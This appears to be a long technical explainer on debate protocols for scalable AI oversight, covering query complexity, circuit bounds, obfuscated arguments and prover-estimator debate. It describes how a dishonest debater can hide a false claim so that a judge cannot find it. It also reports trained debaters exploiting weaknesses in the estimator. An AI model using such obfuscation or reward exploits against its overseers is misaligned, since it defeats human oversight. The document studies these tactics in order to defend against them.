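The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a human who gets some fraction ε of questions wrong. A reader asked how anyone could choose ε, since many of the questions developers want to ask people have no known right answer to check their answers against. Without an estimate of ε, a designer can't tell how much redundancy a program needs.

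### When the run is too long to write out

Every extra question lengthens the run that Alice must write out and Bob must examine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a key limitation that the debaters must be able to produce reasoning that people could check in full with enough time and care.

For some tasks this may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that has learned shortcuts from its training data. The model reaches an answer in relatively few steps, but people can't judge those steps, and reasoning they could judge might be as long as the entire training set. For example, a model might recognise at once that a sentence sounds unnatural in Icelandic because it has learned patterns from millions of other sentences. To justify this in steps that someone who speaks no Icelandic could check, it might have to go through a large share of those sentences.

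The post argues that a version people can judge should exist in principle, because human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and on a widely held view in computer science, a standard computer can simulate any other computation with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be enormous. If the model takes a million steps and the version for people takes the square of that number, Alice would have to write a trillion lines, which would take more than 300 years at 100 lines a second. The verifier would still need only one human answer, but the debate would take too long to reach that question.

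Li and colleagues say doubly-efficient debate solves a more limited class of problems than the protocol that followed it. Recursive debate is one way to solve a broader class. Alice gives a short argument and expands only the part that Bob disputes, but Bob has to choose that part without seeing the full run.

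## Counting how much of the transcript the judge reads

A recursive debate ends at one small claim, but the verifier still has to read enough of the exchange to identify that claim and decide whether it is true. *Debate is efficient with your time*, submitted by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on 9 February 2026, counts only the bits the verifier reads. The paper leaves out the human-judgement oracle, so a long enough computation could answer every question. It also gives the debaters unlimited computing power and lets them write as much as they like, which sets aside the problem of runs too long to write out.

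### Debate Query Complexity

Let f be a function that takes an input x of n bits and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Alice claims that f(x) = 1 and Bob claims that f(x) = 0. They take turns adding to the transcript until each has written k bits. The verifier then reads bits one at a time, from the transcript or from x, and can choose each one based on what it has read so far. When it stops, it names the winner.

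The rules are valid if, for every x, the debater with the right answer can win no matter what the other debater writes. The **Debate Query Complexity** of f, DQC(f), is the smallest b such that some valid debate has a verifier that reads at most b bits. It is at most n, because a verifier can ignore the debaters, read the whole input and work out the answer. This model doesn't count the verifier's calculations.

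### Two ways to check a circuit

Both upper bounds start from a circuit for f. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute one bit from two incoming bits. Its size s is the number of gates, and its depth d is the number of gates on the longest path from an input bit to the output. Everyone knows the wiring in advance, so the verifier doesn't have to read it.

One method is to walk down from the output to an input bit. Suppose the circuit has only AND gates, which output 1 if both incoming bits are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if at least one of them is. Any negations apply directly to the input bits. Alice claims that the output is 1, and the debate continues as follows:

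1. At an OR gate, Alice picks one of the two incoming wires and claims that it carries a 1.
2. At an AND gate, Alice's claim requires both wires to carry a 1, so Bob picks one that he says carries a 0.
3. After at most d choices, they reach an input bit. The verifier reads the choices, which lead it to that bit, and then reads the bit.

Alice can keep every wire on the path at 1 if she is right about the output, and Bob can keep every wire at 0 if she is wrong. Each choice of "left" or "right" is one bit, so the verifier reads at most d + 1 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this method from Karchmer–Wigderson games, which are used to study how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together.

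The other method is cross-examination, as in the one-query protocol. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from the two bits that feed it. The verifier reads the name, the gate's value and the two incoming bits. Naming one of s gates takes log s bits (base 2), so the verifier reads log s + 3 bits in total. If Alice writes a correct record that ends in 0, she has conceded, and Bob can show this by naming the output gate. This method works with any kind of two-input gate.

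Suppose the input has a million bits and f computes whether the number of 1s is odd. A circuit of AND and OR gates can compute f with a depth of 40, because the input has to be halved 20 times and each halving takes two layers. The walk therefore takes 41 bits. With gates that compute the parity of two bits, just under a million gates are enough, so cross-examination takes 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If f instead computes whether all the bits are 1, the circuit is a tree of AND gates with a depth of 20, and the walk takes 21 bits, two fewer than cross-examination.

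In any debate about either question, the verifier must read more than 19 bits. The first location it reads is fixed, the second can depend on the one bit it has read, the third on two bits, and so on. Over all possible runs, a verifier that reads b bits can therefore visit at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵇ⁻¹ = 2ᵇ − 1 locations. Changing an input bit outside those locations can never change the winner. So if f depends on all n input bits, 2ᵇ − 1 must be at least n, which makes b greater than log n. With 19 bits, the verifier could reach only 524,287 locations, about half of the input.

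### Cross-examining the verifier

Some functions have no known small circuit but do have a debate that is easy to judge. Turn-limited Go is an example, since perfect play is hard to compute but a finished board is easy to score. The cross-examination lemma of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers these functions. If f has a debate whose verifier is a circuit with m gates, then DQC(f) ≤ log m + 3, however many bits the original verifier reads.

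The debaters hold the original debate. Alice then writes out the value of every gate in the verifier's circuit when it runs on the input and the finished transcript. The final value is a verdict in her favour. Bob names a gate, and a new verifier checks only that gate. If a bit that feeds the gate comes from the input or the original transcript, the new verifier looks it up there.

As in the one-query protocol, a true record contains no error for Bob to point to. If an honest Bob has won the original debate, any record that shows a win for Alice contains a false gate.

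Applying the lemma again to the new verifier doesn't keep reducing the count. A verifier that reads b bits may need a circuit with about 2ᵇ gates. The lemma takes the logarithm of that size and adds 3, which gives about b + 3 bits.

The lemma leads to the paper's main theorem, which states that the functions a verifier can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in **PSPACE/poly**. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The advice for million-bit inputs could be a table of useful constants, but it couldn't contain the answer for every input, because there are too many.

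The proof that O(log n) bits are enough for everything in PSPACE/poly starts from the result of Irving and colleagues that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time verifier. The same holds with advice, and the verifier for each input length is then a circuit with at most nᶜ gates, for some constant c. By the lemma, the judge needs to read only c log n + 3 bits.

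For the converse, suppose a verifier reads at most a log n bits, for some constant a. Across all the bit sequences it might read, it visits fewer than nᵃ locations, so the debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript and keep its length polynomial. A table can describe the verifier by listing where it looks next, or who wins, after each sequence of bits it might have read. The table also has polynomial size, so it can serve as the advice. This gives an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time verifier and advice, and every problem that such a debate can decide is in PSPACE/poly.

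Even for one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the verifier may need to read very little of the transcript. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker gives the example of quantified Boolean formulas. These are chains of "there is" and "for all" followed by a logical formula, like the debate formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. The debaters take turns choosing values for the variables, and the verifier then evaluates the formula. A circuit with O(n) gates can do that, so by the lemma the verifier needs to read log n bits plus a constant.

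### Twenty bits for a million-bit input

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, regardless of the computational complexity of the problem. Twenty bits is the minimum for a function that depends on the whole input. The upper bound they prove depends on the size of the circuit:

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the verifier reads | Length of Alice's record |
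|---|---|---|
| n (a million) | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| n² (a trillion) | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| n³ (a million trillion) | 63 | 125 petabytes |

The notation O(log n) hides these differences because the degree of the polynomial becomes a constant factor, with log n² equal to 2 log n and log n³ equal to 3 log n. For a problem that an algorithm can solve with S units of memory, Drucker gives the size of the verifier's circuit as about S², ignoring logarithmic factors. The verifier reads somewhat more than 43 bits if the algorithm needs about n units of memory, and somewhat more than 83 if it needs n².

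All of these numbers are small, and 83 bits would fit in eleven typed characters. The growth of the transcript is a bigger practical problem. Each step down the table adds only 20 bits to what the judge reads but makes Alice's record a million times as long, and DQC doesn't count that added length.

A cleverer debate can't always bring the number of bits the verifier reads back down to about 20. A verifier that reads b bits amounts to a table with about 2ᵇ entries, and there are roughly 2 to the power b × 2ᵇ possible tables. Unless b is close to 2 log n, there are fewer of these tables than functions that have circuits with n² gates. So for some functions of a million bits with circuits of about a trillion gates, the verifier must read about 40 bits in any debate, which means the bound of 43 is close to the best possible for these functions.

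### Why log n + 6 would be a breakthrough

The counting argument shows that such functions exist, but it doesn't identify one. Proving that an explicit function, such as one in P, has a high DQC would also solve an old problem about circuits.

A proof that DQC(f) ≥ log n + 6 for some explicit f would show that every circuit computing f needs at least 8n gates. Nobody has proved that an explicit function needs that many. The bound would follow because cross-examination gives DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3 for any circuit with s gates that computes f. Together, the two inequalities give log s + 3 ≥ log n + 6, so log s ≥ log n + 3 and s ≥ 8n.

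It is surprising that such a weak claim remains unproven. Li and Yang (2021) point out in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* that almost every function needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, but nobody knows whether any function in NP needs 10n. For circuits with arbitrary two-input gates, Blum's 1984 bound of about 3n stood for more than 30 years until Find and colleagues raised it by n/86. Li and Yang then reached about 3.1n.

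The record has since risen to 4n − O(log n), for a function in the class P. In *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, Yianni and Allahyar (2026) credit this result to Mishra and Santhanam. 3-SAT, the standard example of a hard problem in NP, asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part clauses. Most complexity theorists expect it to need more than polynomially many gates, but Yianni and Allahyar prove a bound of about 2.43n for their encoding.

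Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their threshold with Iwama and Morizumi's older bound of about 5n, which applies only to circuits without parity gates. A bound of 8n would exceed that one too.

The usual method of proof is gate elimination. A researcher fixes some of the input bits to chosen values, shows that each choice makes several gates unnecessary, and adds up the gates removed. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), one formalisation of this method can't prove a bound better than 5n. A proof about debates might avoid this limit or run into it too.

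Rounding makes the implication slightly weaker than the formula suggests. Bob's pointer has a whole number of bits, so for some input lengths a DQC of log n + 6 implies only that the circuit has more than 4n gates. This would still narrowly beat the best known lower bound for circuits with arbitrary gates. A bound of log n + 7 would imply more than 8n gates at every input length.

A high DQC would rule out small verifiers for every debate about f, as well as small circuits for f, because the lemma applies to the verifier of any debate. A result that strong may be false for every function in P. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether all efficiently computable functions have extremely low DQC or whether DQC can be used to prove a new circuit bound.

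### Choosing locations at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in their model, letting the verifier choose locations at random and accept some chance of error saves almost no reading. If f depends on all n of its input bits, a verifier that errs at most a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits. For a million-bit input, allowing randomness and error lowers the minimum from 20 bits to 17.

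For each position i, the proof takes two inputs that differ only in bit i and have opposite answers. Alice plays as she honestly would on the input where she is right, and Bob does the same for the input where he is right. The resulting transcript could have come from a debate about either input, so the verifier can't reliably name the right winner without reading bit i.

A verifier that reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can visit fewer than n/8 locations, so at least seven-eighths of the input bits are ones it never reads. For each of those positions, it gives the same verdict on both inputs and gets one of them wrong. Its error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than a third. Random choices don't help, because a randomised verifier is a mixture of fixed ones, and each of them fails this often on average.

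Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to replace a random verifier that reads q bits with a deterministic one, which takes a majority vote over 12(2k + n) fixed versions of the random verifier. Carrying out the whole vote would require a great deal of reading, but with cross-examination the judge only has to check one disputed gate. The judge reads fewer than q + log(2k + n) + 10 bits in total.

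The lower bound of log n − 3 depends on counting the input bits that the verifier reads. Complexity theorists had studied debates without counting those bits long before anyone proposed debate for AI systems. Drucker describes a 1990s result by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor that counts only the bits read from the debate. A randomised verifier needs to read only a constant number of them to decide any problem in PSPACE, with a limited probability of error.

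In that setting, random bits replace Bob's pointer. Drucker improved the construction so that the verifier needs only slightly more than log s random bits to choose what to read, where s is the size of the original verifier's circuit. A pointer to one of s gates is about as long, but the verifier can generate random bits itself instead of reading a pointer from the transcript. The log n − 3 bound therefore sets a minimum on how much of the input a verifier must read, but doesn't show that it must read that much of the debate.

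This construction would be hard to use with a human judge. The debaters have to write in an error-correcting code so that a false claim affects a large share of the transcript, and Alice ends with a specially encoded proof. A few bits of such a proof would mean nothing to a person. The theorem behind these proofs can also fail when a computation calls an oracle.

### Bits and questions

In cross-examination, most of the bits the verifier reads identify the gate that Bob disputes. For a circuit with a trillion gates, 40 of the 43 bits do this, and the other three are used to check the gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that their verifier only has to repeat the location Bob gives, work out two others from it and evaluate one gate. A program could do all of that without taking any human time.

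A human query is a much larger unit than a bit. In the review of caffeine studies, 11 bits are enough to identify one of the 1,200 judgements, and a person can read a line number in a second, but making the judgement takes an expert ten minutes. Mistaking 43 bits for 43 such queries would therefore lead to an estimate of more than seven hours of expert time for the debate.

Counting the expert's reading in bits doesn't solve the problem, because the count doesn't measure how hard the disputed passage is to judge. If the passage has 3,000 characters at eight bits each, the expert reads 24,000 bits, and the 11-bit address adds little to that.

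Chen and colleagues report the verifier's running time and its number of oracle queries separately, and the two can differ widely. In one of their protocols, the verifier makes a single oracle query but takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input. For a debate with a human judge, a developer would need to know both how many questions the person answers and how much they have to read for each.

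### Limited debaters, opaque verifiers and human values

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debates between real language models show the logarithmic growth their theory predicts. Several of their other open problems concern assumptions that would fail in such a test.

One assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This isn't needed if f has a circuit small enough for the debaters to evaluate, but it matters when the original debate requires perfect play, as in the Go example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the judge can still read only a logarithmic number of bits when debaters have realistic limits. Li and colleagues later analysed limited debaters, but they count queries to the human-judgement oracle, so their results don't give the number of bits read.

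They also ask what happens when the verifier is a large language model or another system whose structure the debaters can't exploit. The cross-examination lemma requires Alice to write out the verifier's calculation gate by gate and Bob to recognise a false gate. A human judge is an extreme case, because nobody has a circuit diagram of the judge's reasoning. Without one, the lemma can't shorten the debate the judge has to read.

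The remaining question about people is how to count queries about human values in the total. Chen and colleagues note that debate can still decide everything in PSPACE when the computation has access to an oracle, but this result doesn't show how much the verifier has to read.

In the one-query protocol, the address Bob gives when he disputes a human judgement is still short, but the verifier also has to read the full question. The total amount read therefore stays small only if the debaters can reduce their dispute to a short question that a person can answer reliably.

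## Debates over arguments too long to write out

The one-query protocol saves human time by giving the debaters more work. Alice must write out every step of her argument in a form a person could check, and Bob must go through each one. Recursive debate is meant to reduce the debaters' work too, by having Alice expand only the parts of her argument that Bob disputes.

### A second oracle for what the debaters know

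*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this situation with two oracles. H stands for human judgement, and D stands for what the debaters have learned in training. Both return yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. For instance, if the judge speaks no Icelandic, H might return "I don't know" when asked whether an Icelandic sentence sounds natural, while D returns yes or no.

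The model assumes that people could check any of D's answers given enough time. A program that consults only H can reproduce D's answer to a question z in about c(|z|) steps, where |z| is the question's length and c is a cost function. Without such a link between the oracles, nobody could use human judgement to check D.

Suppose Alice reaches her answer in t steps with D's help. Each step puts a question of length t to D, and justifying one of D's answers takes as many steps as the question is long. The full argument that a person could check then has t × t = t² steps. A depth-two protocol avoids writing most of them:

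1. Alice writes out her t steps, including D's answers.
2. Bob names one step that he claims is wrong.
3. If that step is an answer from D, Alice writes out the t steps that justify it.
4. Bob names one step of the justification.
5. The verifier checks that step, with at most one question to the human.

Alice writes 2t steps instead of t². If t is a million and she writes 100 steps a second, she finishes in less than six hours, whereas the full argument would take more than 300 years.

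Adding levels saves more writing. Suppose D's answers depend on those of a simpler oracle, whose answers depend on a simpler one, and so on down to H. A debate with k levels of t steps each takes about kt steps and still asks the human at most one question, while the full argument has tᵏ steps. With four levels of a thousand steps each, Alice writes 4,000 lines of a trillion-line argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

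This saving depends on Bob knowing which part of Alice's argument to challenge. In the one-query protocol, he can run the program himself and compare each line. In a recursive debate, Alice's argument may consist of questions to which D returns "I don't know". She can still answer them so that one answer is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob would have to expand all t answers to be sure of finding the false one, which brings the work back to t² steps. Researchers call this an **obfuscated argument**.

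Factoring is an example. An ordinary computer can quickly test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, but it has no known efficient way to find the factors. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She cuts the numbers between 1 and x into a thousand intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false. Bob knows from the primality test that Alice is wrong, but he can't tell which interval to dispute. If he guesses, his chance of being right is at most 2 in 1,000, and Alice then cuts the interval he chose into a thousand smaller ones.

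If Bob could always choose correctly, he could also factor x. If x has 2,048 bits, its smaller prime factor has at most 1,024 bits, so he could find it with about 1,024 correct choices between two halves of the range. RSA encryption relies on factoring numbers this large being infeasible.

### What happened in debates between people

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, debaters could construct an obfuscated argument for every question in OpenAI's physics debates. They had no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

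They describe a general recipe, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false, because F is false. If A is false, "if A, then F" counts as true in logic, so only A is false. With a slightly longer formula, Alice can split each claim again, so that a true claim yields two true ones and a false claim yields one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and Bob can say only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

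An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one to the judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. With arguments this long, either debater can say that the other's must contain an error somewhere.

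Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. If the debaters work in polynomial time, this limits debate to roughly the class MA, the problems where a polynomial-time checker using random choices can verify a proof of a "yes" answer. MA is much closer to NP than to PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem.

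The evidence for obfuscation in practice comes from a small group working on physics puzzles. According to a reply under the post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano also doubted that the factoring example would fool a judge, because a proof that a primality test works looks very different from a search through intervals.

### Testing whether Alice knows the answer

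*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a remedy in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring debate, Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some interval. If the copy gets it wrong, Bob can continue the debate on that question, since he knows the answer. Otherwise, he must dispute a step of the original argument.

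Bob therefore needs to create questions whose answers he knows and which Alice can't distinguish from real ones. This is sometimes impossible. For example, nobody can work backwards from the output of a hash function to its input. Suppose the task is to find a string w that, combined with a given string x, hashes to all zeros. Bob can't produce an example with a known solution without solving the puzzle himself. If each puzzle instead comes with its own target, he can choose x and w and use their hash as the target.

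Alice could also answer "I don't know" to every test question. To hold that against her, the rules would need to establish that the test questions are as hard as the real ones. The researchers acknowledged in the discussion that they didn't know how to formalise this.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in a 2025 preprint, gives Bob an easier task. He no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then chooses where the debate continues. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected an error in the original theorem and set out the protocol as follows:

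1. Alice states whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The verifier draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities, and a fixed program works out what it implies for the claim Alice has just split. If Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction Alice named, she gains on average.
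5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
6. Once the claim is small enough to judge directly, a copy of Alice without the debate's context supplies the evidence, and the human judges it. The verifier compares this judgement with Bob's probability.

Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. In round k, which counts down from d to 0, Alice's reward is rᵏ × a × (v − p). The value of a is +1 if she said Bob's estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. p is Bob's estimate, and v is 1 or 0, depending on the program's result or, in the last round, the human's answer. Alice also receives rᵈ⁺¹ at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Since r is less than 1, later rounds are weighted more heavily.

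### How stability limits the arguments Alice can use

Bob can defeat an obfuscated argument by assigning a small chance of error to each of many sub-claims. He could do the same to an honest argument if tiny errors in its sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires an honest Alice to use a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds despite such errors.

Suppose each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of coming out wrong. The argument is **ρ-stable** if the conclusion then has at most a ρε chance of coming out wrong, for every ε and however the errors are correlated. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

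Suppose six of nine trials found a benefit from caffeine, and the claim is that most did. Reversing that majority requires at least two of the six to be wrong. Bob could arrange his probabilities so that two of the six, chosen at random, are always wrong. Each of the six then has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 3. If the six failed independently at the same rate, the conclusion would be wrong only about 65% of the time.

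Mathematicians call ρ fractional block sensitivity. Each group of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if every sub-claim in it changed gets a weight, and the weights of the groups containing any one sub-claim can add up to at most 1. The largest possible total weight is ρ. Six trials form 15 pairs, and each trial belongs to five of them, so every pair can have a weight of one-fifth, for a total of 3.

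The 2025 preprint defined stability using the conditional probability that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability.

For a majority of 50 papers out of 99, which a single error reverses, ρ is 50. An argument that needs all q of its sub-claims to be true is the least stable kind possible, with a ρ of q. The usual way to split a computation of T steps is an argument of this kind, because Alice claims that both halves are correct. Each split has a ρ of 2, so the product over log T splits is T, and the protocol loses its advantage over checking every step.

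The conclusion of a mathematical proof often depends on every step. In a code review, Alice, the prover, might instead provide many overlapping tests, so that her conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and reserve prover-estimator debate for less exact ones.

### Why lying doesn't pay for Bob

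In the caffeine example, stability and rising stakes protect an honest Alice. Suppose the debate has one split, so Alice's opening reward is at most 1/9, the next round is worth up to 1/3 and the last up to 1. If both debaters are honest, Alice ends with 1/9.

Now suppose Bob gives the true main claim a probability of only 40%. This reduces Alice's expected opening reward to about 0.04. If Bob then estimates the nine trials honestly, their majority contradicts his 40%, and Alice earns a third of the 60-point gap, which is 0.2. He can avoid the contradiction by making the majority fail 60% of the time, but that requires lowering his probabilities for the six supporting trials to an average of 80%, so at least one must be 80% or less. Alice picks that trial, the human confirms it, and she earns at least 0.2 in the last round. Either way, she ends with about 0.24 or more, and Bob does worse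 than if he had told the truth.

In longer debates, Bob can reduce his error by at most a factor of ρ with each split, but the stakes rise by the same factor, so lying never becomes worthwhile.

### Why obfuscation doesn't pay for Alice

Suppose instead that Alice's argument contains one false sub-claim among q, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each sub-claim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 1/q. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 1/q², and the reward she can win falls with it. In the factoring debate, Bob's primality test also lets him give her main claim a probability of zero, so she loses the opening reward.

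More generally, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some small test built from Alice's abilities can tell his answers from the true ones, the proof adjusts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. After at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments, no such test has an advantage of δ or more, averaged over the questions.

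Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and can be fairly small relative to Alice, but a developer would have to find him through training.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers yes-or-no questions where either answer has a proof that people could check given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure success by Alice's expected reward:

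- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, this holds for at least 1 − 2γ of them.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce with more computation.

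Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, she may lose, but Bob can still stop her from gaining anything by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires a protocol without the obfuscation problem. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this, so the argument also depends on the stability assumption.

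### One question per debate, but many debates

In the formal protocol, the human answers a single question in the last round. An informal account in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) has the judge check in every round whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier one. If a person did this, the number of human answers would grow with the number of rounds. In the formal version, a program does this check.

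Training still takes many human answers because most debates reveal little. If Bob picks sub-claims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, a developer can expect to run about qᵈ debates before one catches a flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful training signal. With nine sub-claims per split, four splits and a ρ of 3, the number falls from 6,561 to 81, ignoring constant factors. The accounting rule for a single debate counts one query under either protocol. At ten minutes per answer, 81 debates would take 13.5 hours of expert time, compared with about 27 working weeks for 6,561.

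### How much computation Bob needs

Alice does little computation, since each round uses her model only a fixed number of times. Bob does much more computation, using a circuit that the theorem bounds at size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate may call Alice's model. Adding one sub-claim per split makes the circuit at least eight times as large, so q has to stay small.

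The margin η must also be small compared with Alice's reward for honesty. With nine sub-claims, four splits, a ρ of 3 and a target of 95% correct answers, η must be about 1/24,300. Without n and the constant factor, the formula gives about 10^19 calls to Alice's model. A tree of this size has only 6,561 final claims, so Bob would do far better to check them all.

Larger trees favour the protocol only if the argument is stable enough. Each extra level multiplies the size of the full tree by q and the 1/η² in Bob's bound by ρ². The bound can therefore grow more slowly than the full tree only when ρ² is less than q. In the caffeine example, ρ² and q are both 9. If all nine trials had found a benefit, five would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ would be 1.8 and ρ² would be 3.24. This calculation uses an upper bound, and a better proof might show that a much smaller Bob is enough.

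Bob also needs access to whatever Alice knows. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Irving explained that the two debaters should be the same model or similar models, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The one-query protocol is more robust here, since it allows Alice unlimited computing power.

### Averages and equilibria

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that correct answers do better on average over the whole distribution of training questions. The reward may still favour the wrong debater on a particular question, and if that question is unusual, the failure has little effect on the average.

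They also prove that training leads to correct answers if it reaches an Alice-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. This result is weaker than the main theorem because it always requires that Alice can answer her own sub-claims. The guarantee that Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions requires two conditions, answerable sub-claims and a stable argument, each to hold on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. With d = 4 splits and ρ = 3, a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows each condition to fail on only about one question in 24,300.

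To approach this equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. A developer could then judge whether training had worked from Alice's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if she can't provide stable arguments that she knows how to defend.

An early attempt to train such debaters failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model debate reading-comprehension questions, with larger models in place of the human. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, not just to the model's size.

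The experiment is a weak test of the theorem, however. The estimator learned from the correct answers to sub-claims throughout the debate instead of from the protocol's zero-sum rewards, and the untrained model sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment does show that proving that a good Bob exists doesn't make him easy to train.

### Open problems

Barnes argued in the discussion of the 2025 post that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the original problem. She and Christiano had wanted to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile, but the protocol rejects both. She suggested looking for a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work offers one way to achieve stability but doesn't establish whether most questions have stable arguments.

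UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems written for the 2025 version of the theorem, asks whether researchers can remove any of the factors in Bob's circuit size or prove them necessary, and whether another protocol could work with less computation. UK AISI suspects that the exponential-time construction of Bob is unavoidable in general, and asks for natural assumptions that would make a polynomial-time version possible.

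Prover-estimator debate drops the counterarguments of the 2018 game, and UK AISI asks whether a new protocol could restore them without bringing back obfuscation. The last round of prover-estimator debate treats the human's answer as correct, so UK AISI also asks whether Bob could block questions that exploit systematic human errors.

Stability also raises practical problems. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she presents evidence, and a wrong interpretation could make all her evidence irrelevant. The 2025 theorem assumes such steps are known to everyone, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than intentional ones. It asks researchers to formalise the intuition that a debate needs less stability if it only has to prevent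 intentional mistakes.

Redundant evidence might make an argument more stable, as error-correcting codes let a computer tolerate faulty parts. But people would need to know whether the pieces of evidence are independent. If all nine caffeine trials used the same flawed exam, their majority result would be no more reliable than a single trial, even though the protocol would count them as nine independent pieces of evidence.

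## The fewest checks that can catch a false claim

Prover-estimator debate requires stable arguments so that Bob can't hide a false estimate in many small errors. Stability also makes Alice's lies easier to find. If she can reach a false conclusion only by getting many sub-claims wrong, Bob has a fair chance of finding one by checking sub-claims at random.

Li and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in October 2026. They also proved that no checker can work with far fewer questions if asking them is the only way to learn about human judgement.

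### How thinly Alice can spread her errors

Suppose Alice claims that most papers on a drug support it, and reports that 66 out of 99 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support the drug, so at least 17 of her 66 reports are wrong. An expert who examines one of the 66 at random therefore has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. ρ is the inverse of this chance, 66/17, or about 3.9. With the same two-to-one split, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

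If a claim instead needs all 99 of its sub-claims to be true, Alice can put a single error anywhere, so ρ is 99.

In both cases, ρ is the fractional block sensitivity used to measure stability in prover-estimator debate. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing every answer in it reverses the conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a weight w_B ≥ 0, the weights of the blocks containing any one sub-claim add up to at most 1, and ρ is the largest possible total, Σ w_B. Finding ρ is a linear program, a well-understood type of optimisation problem.

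In the drug example, the smallest sensitive blocks are the sets of 17 papers among the 66. If all these sets have the same weight, each paper is in 17/66 of them, so the total weight can reach 66/17.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. The dual here puts weights on the sub-claims instead:
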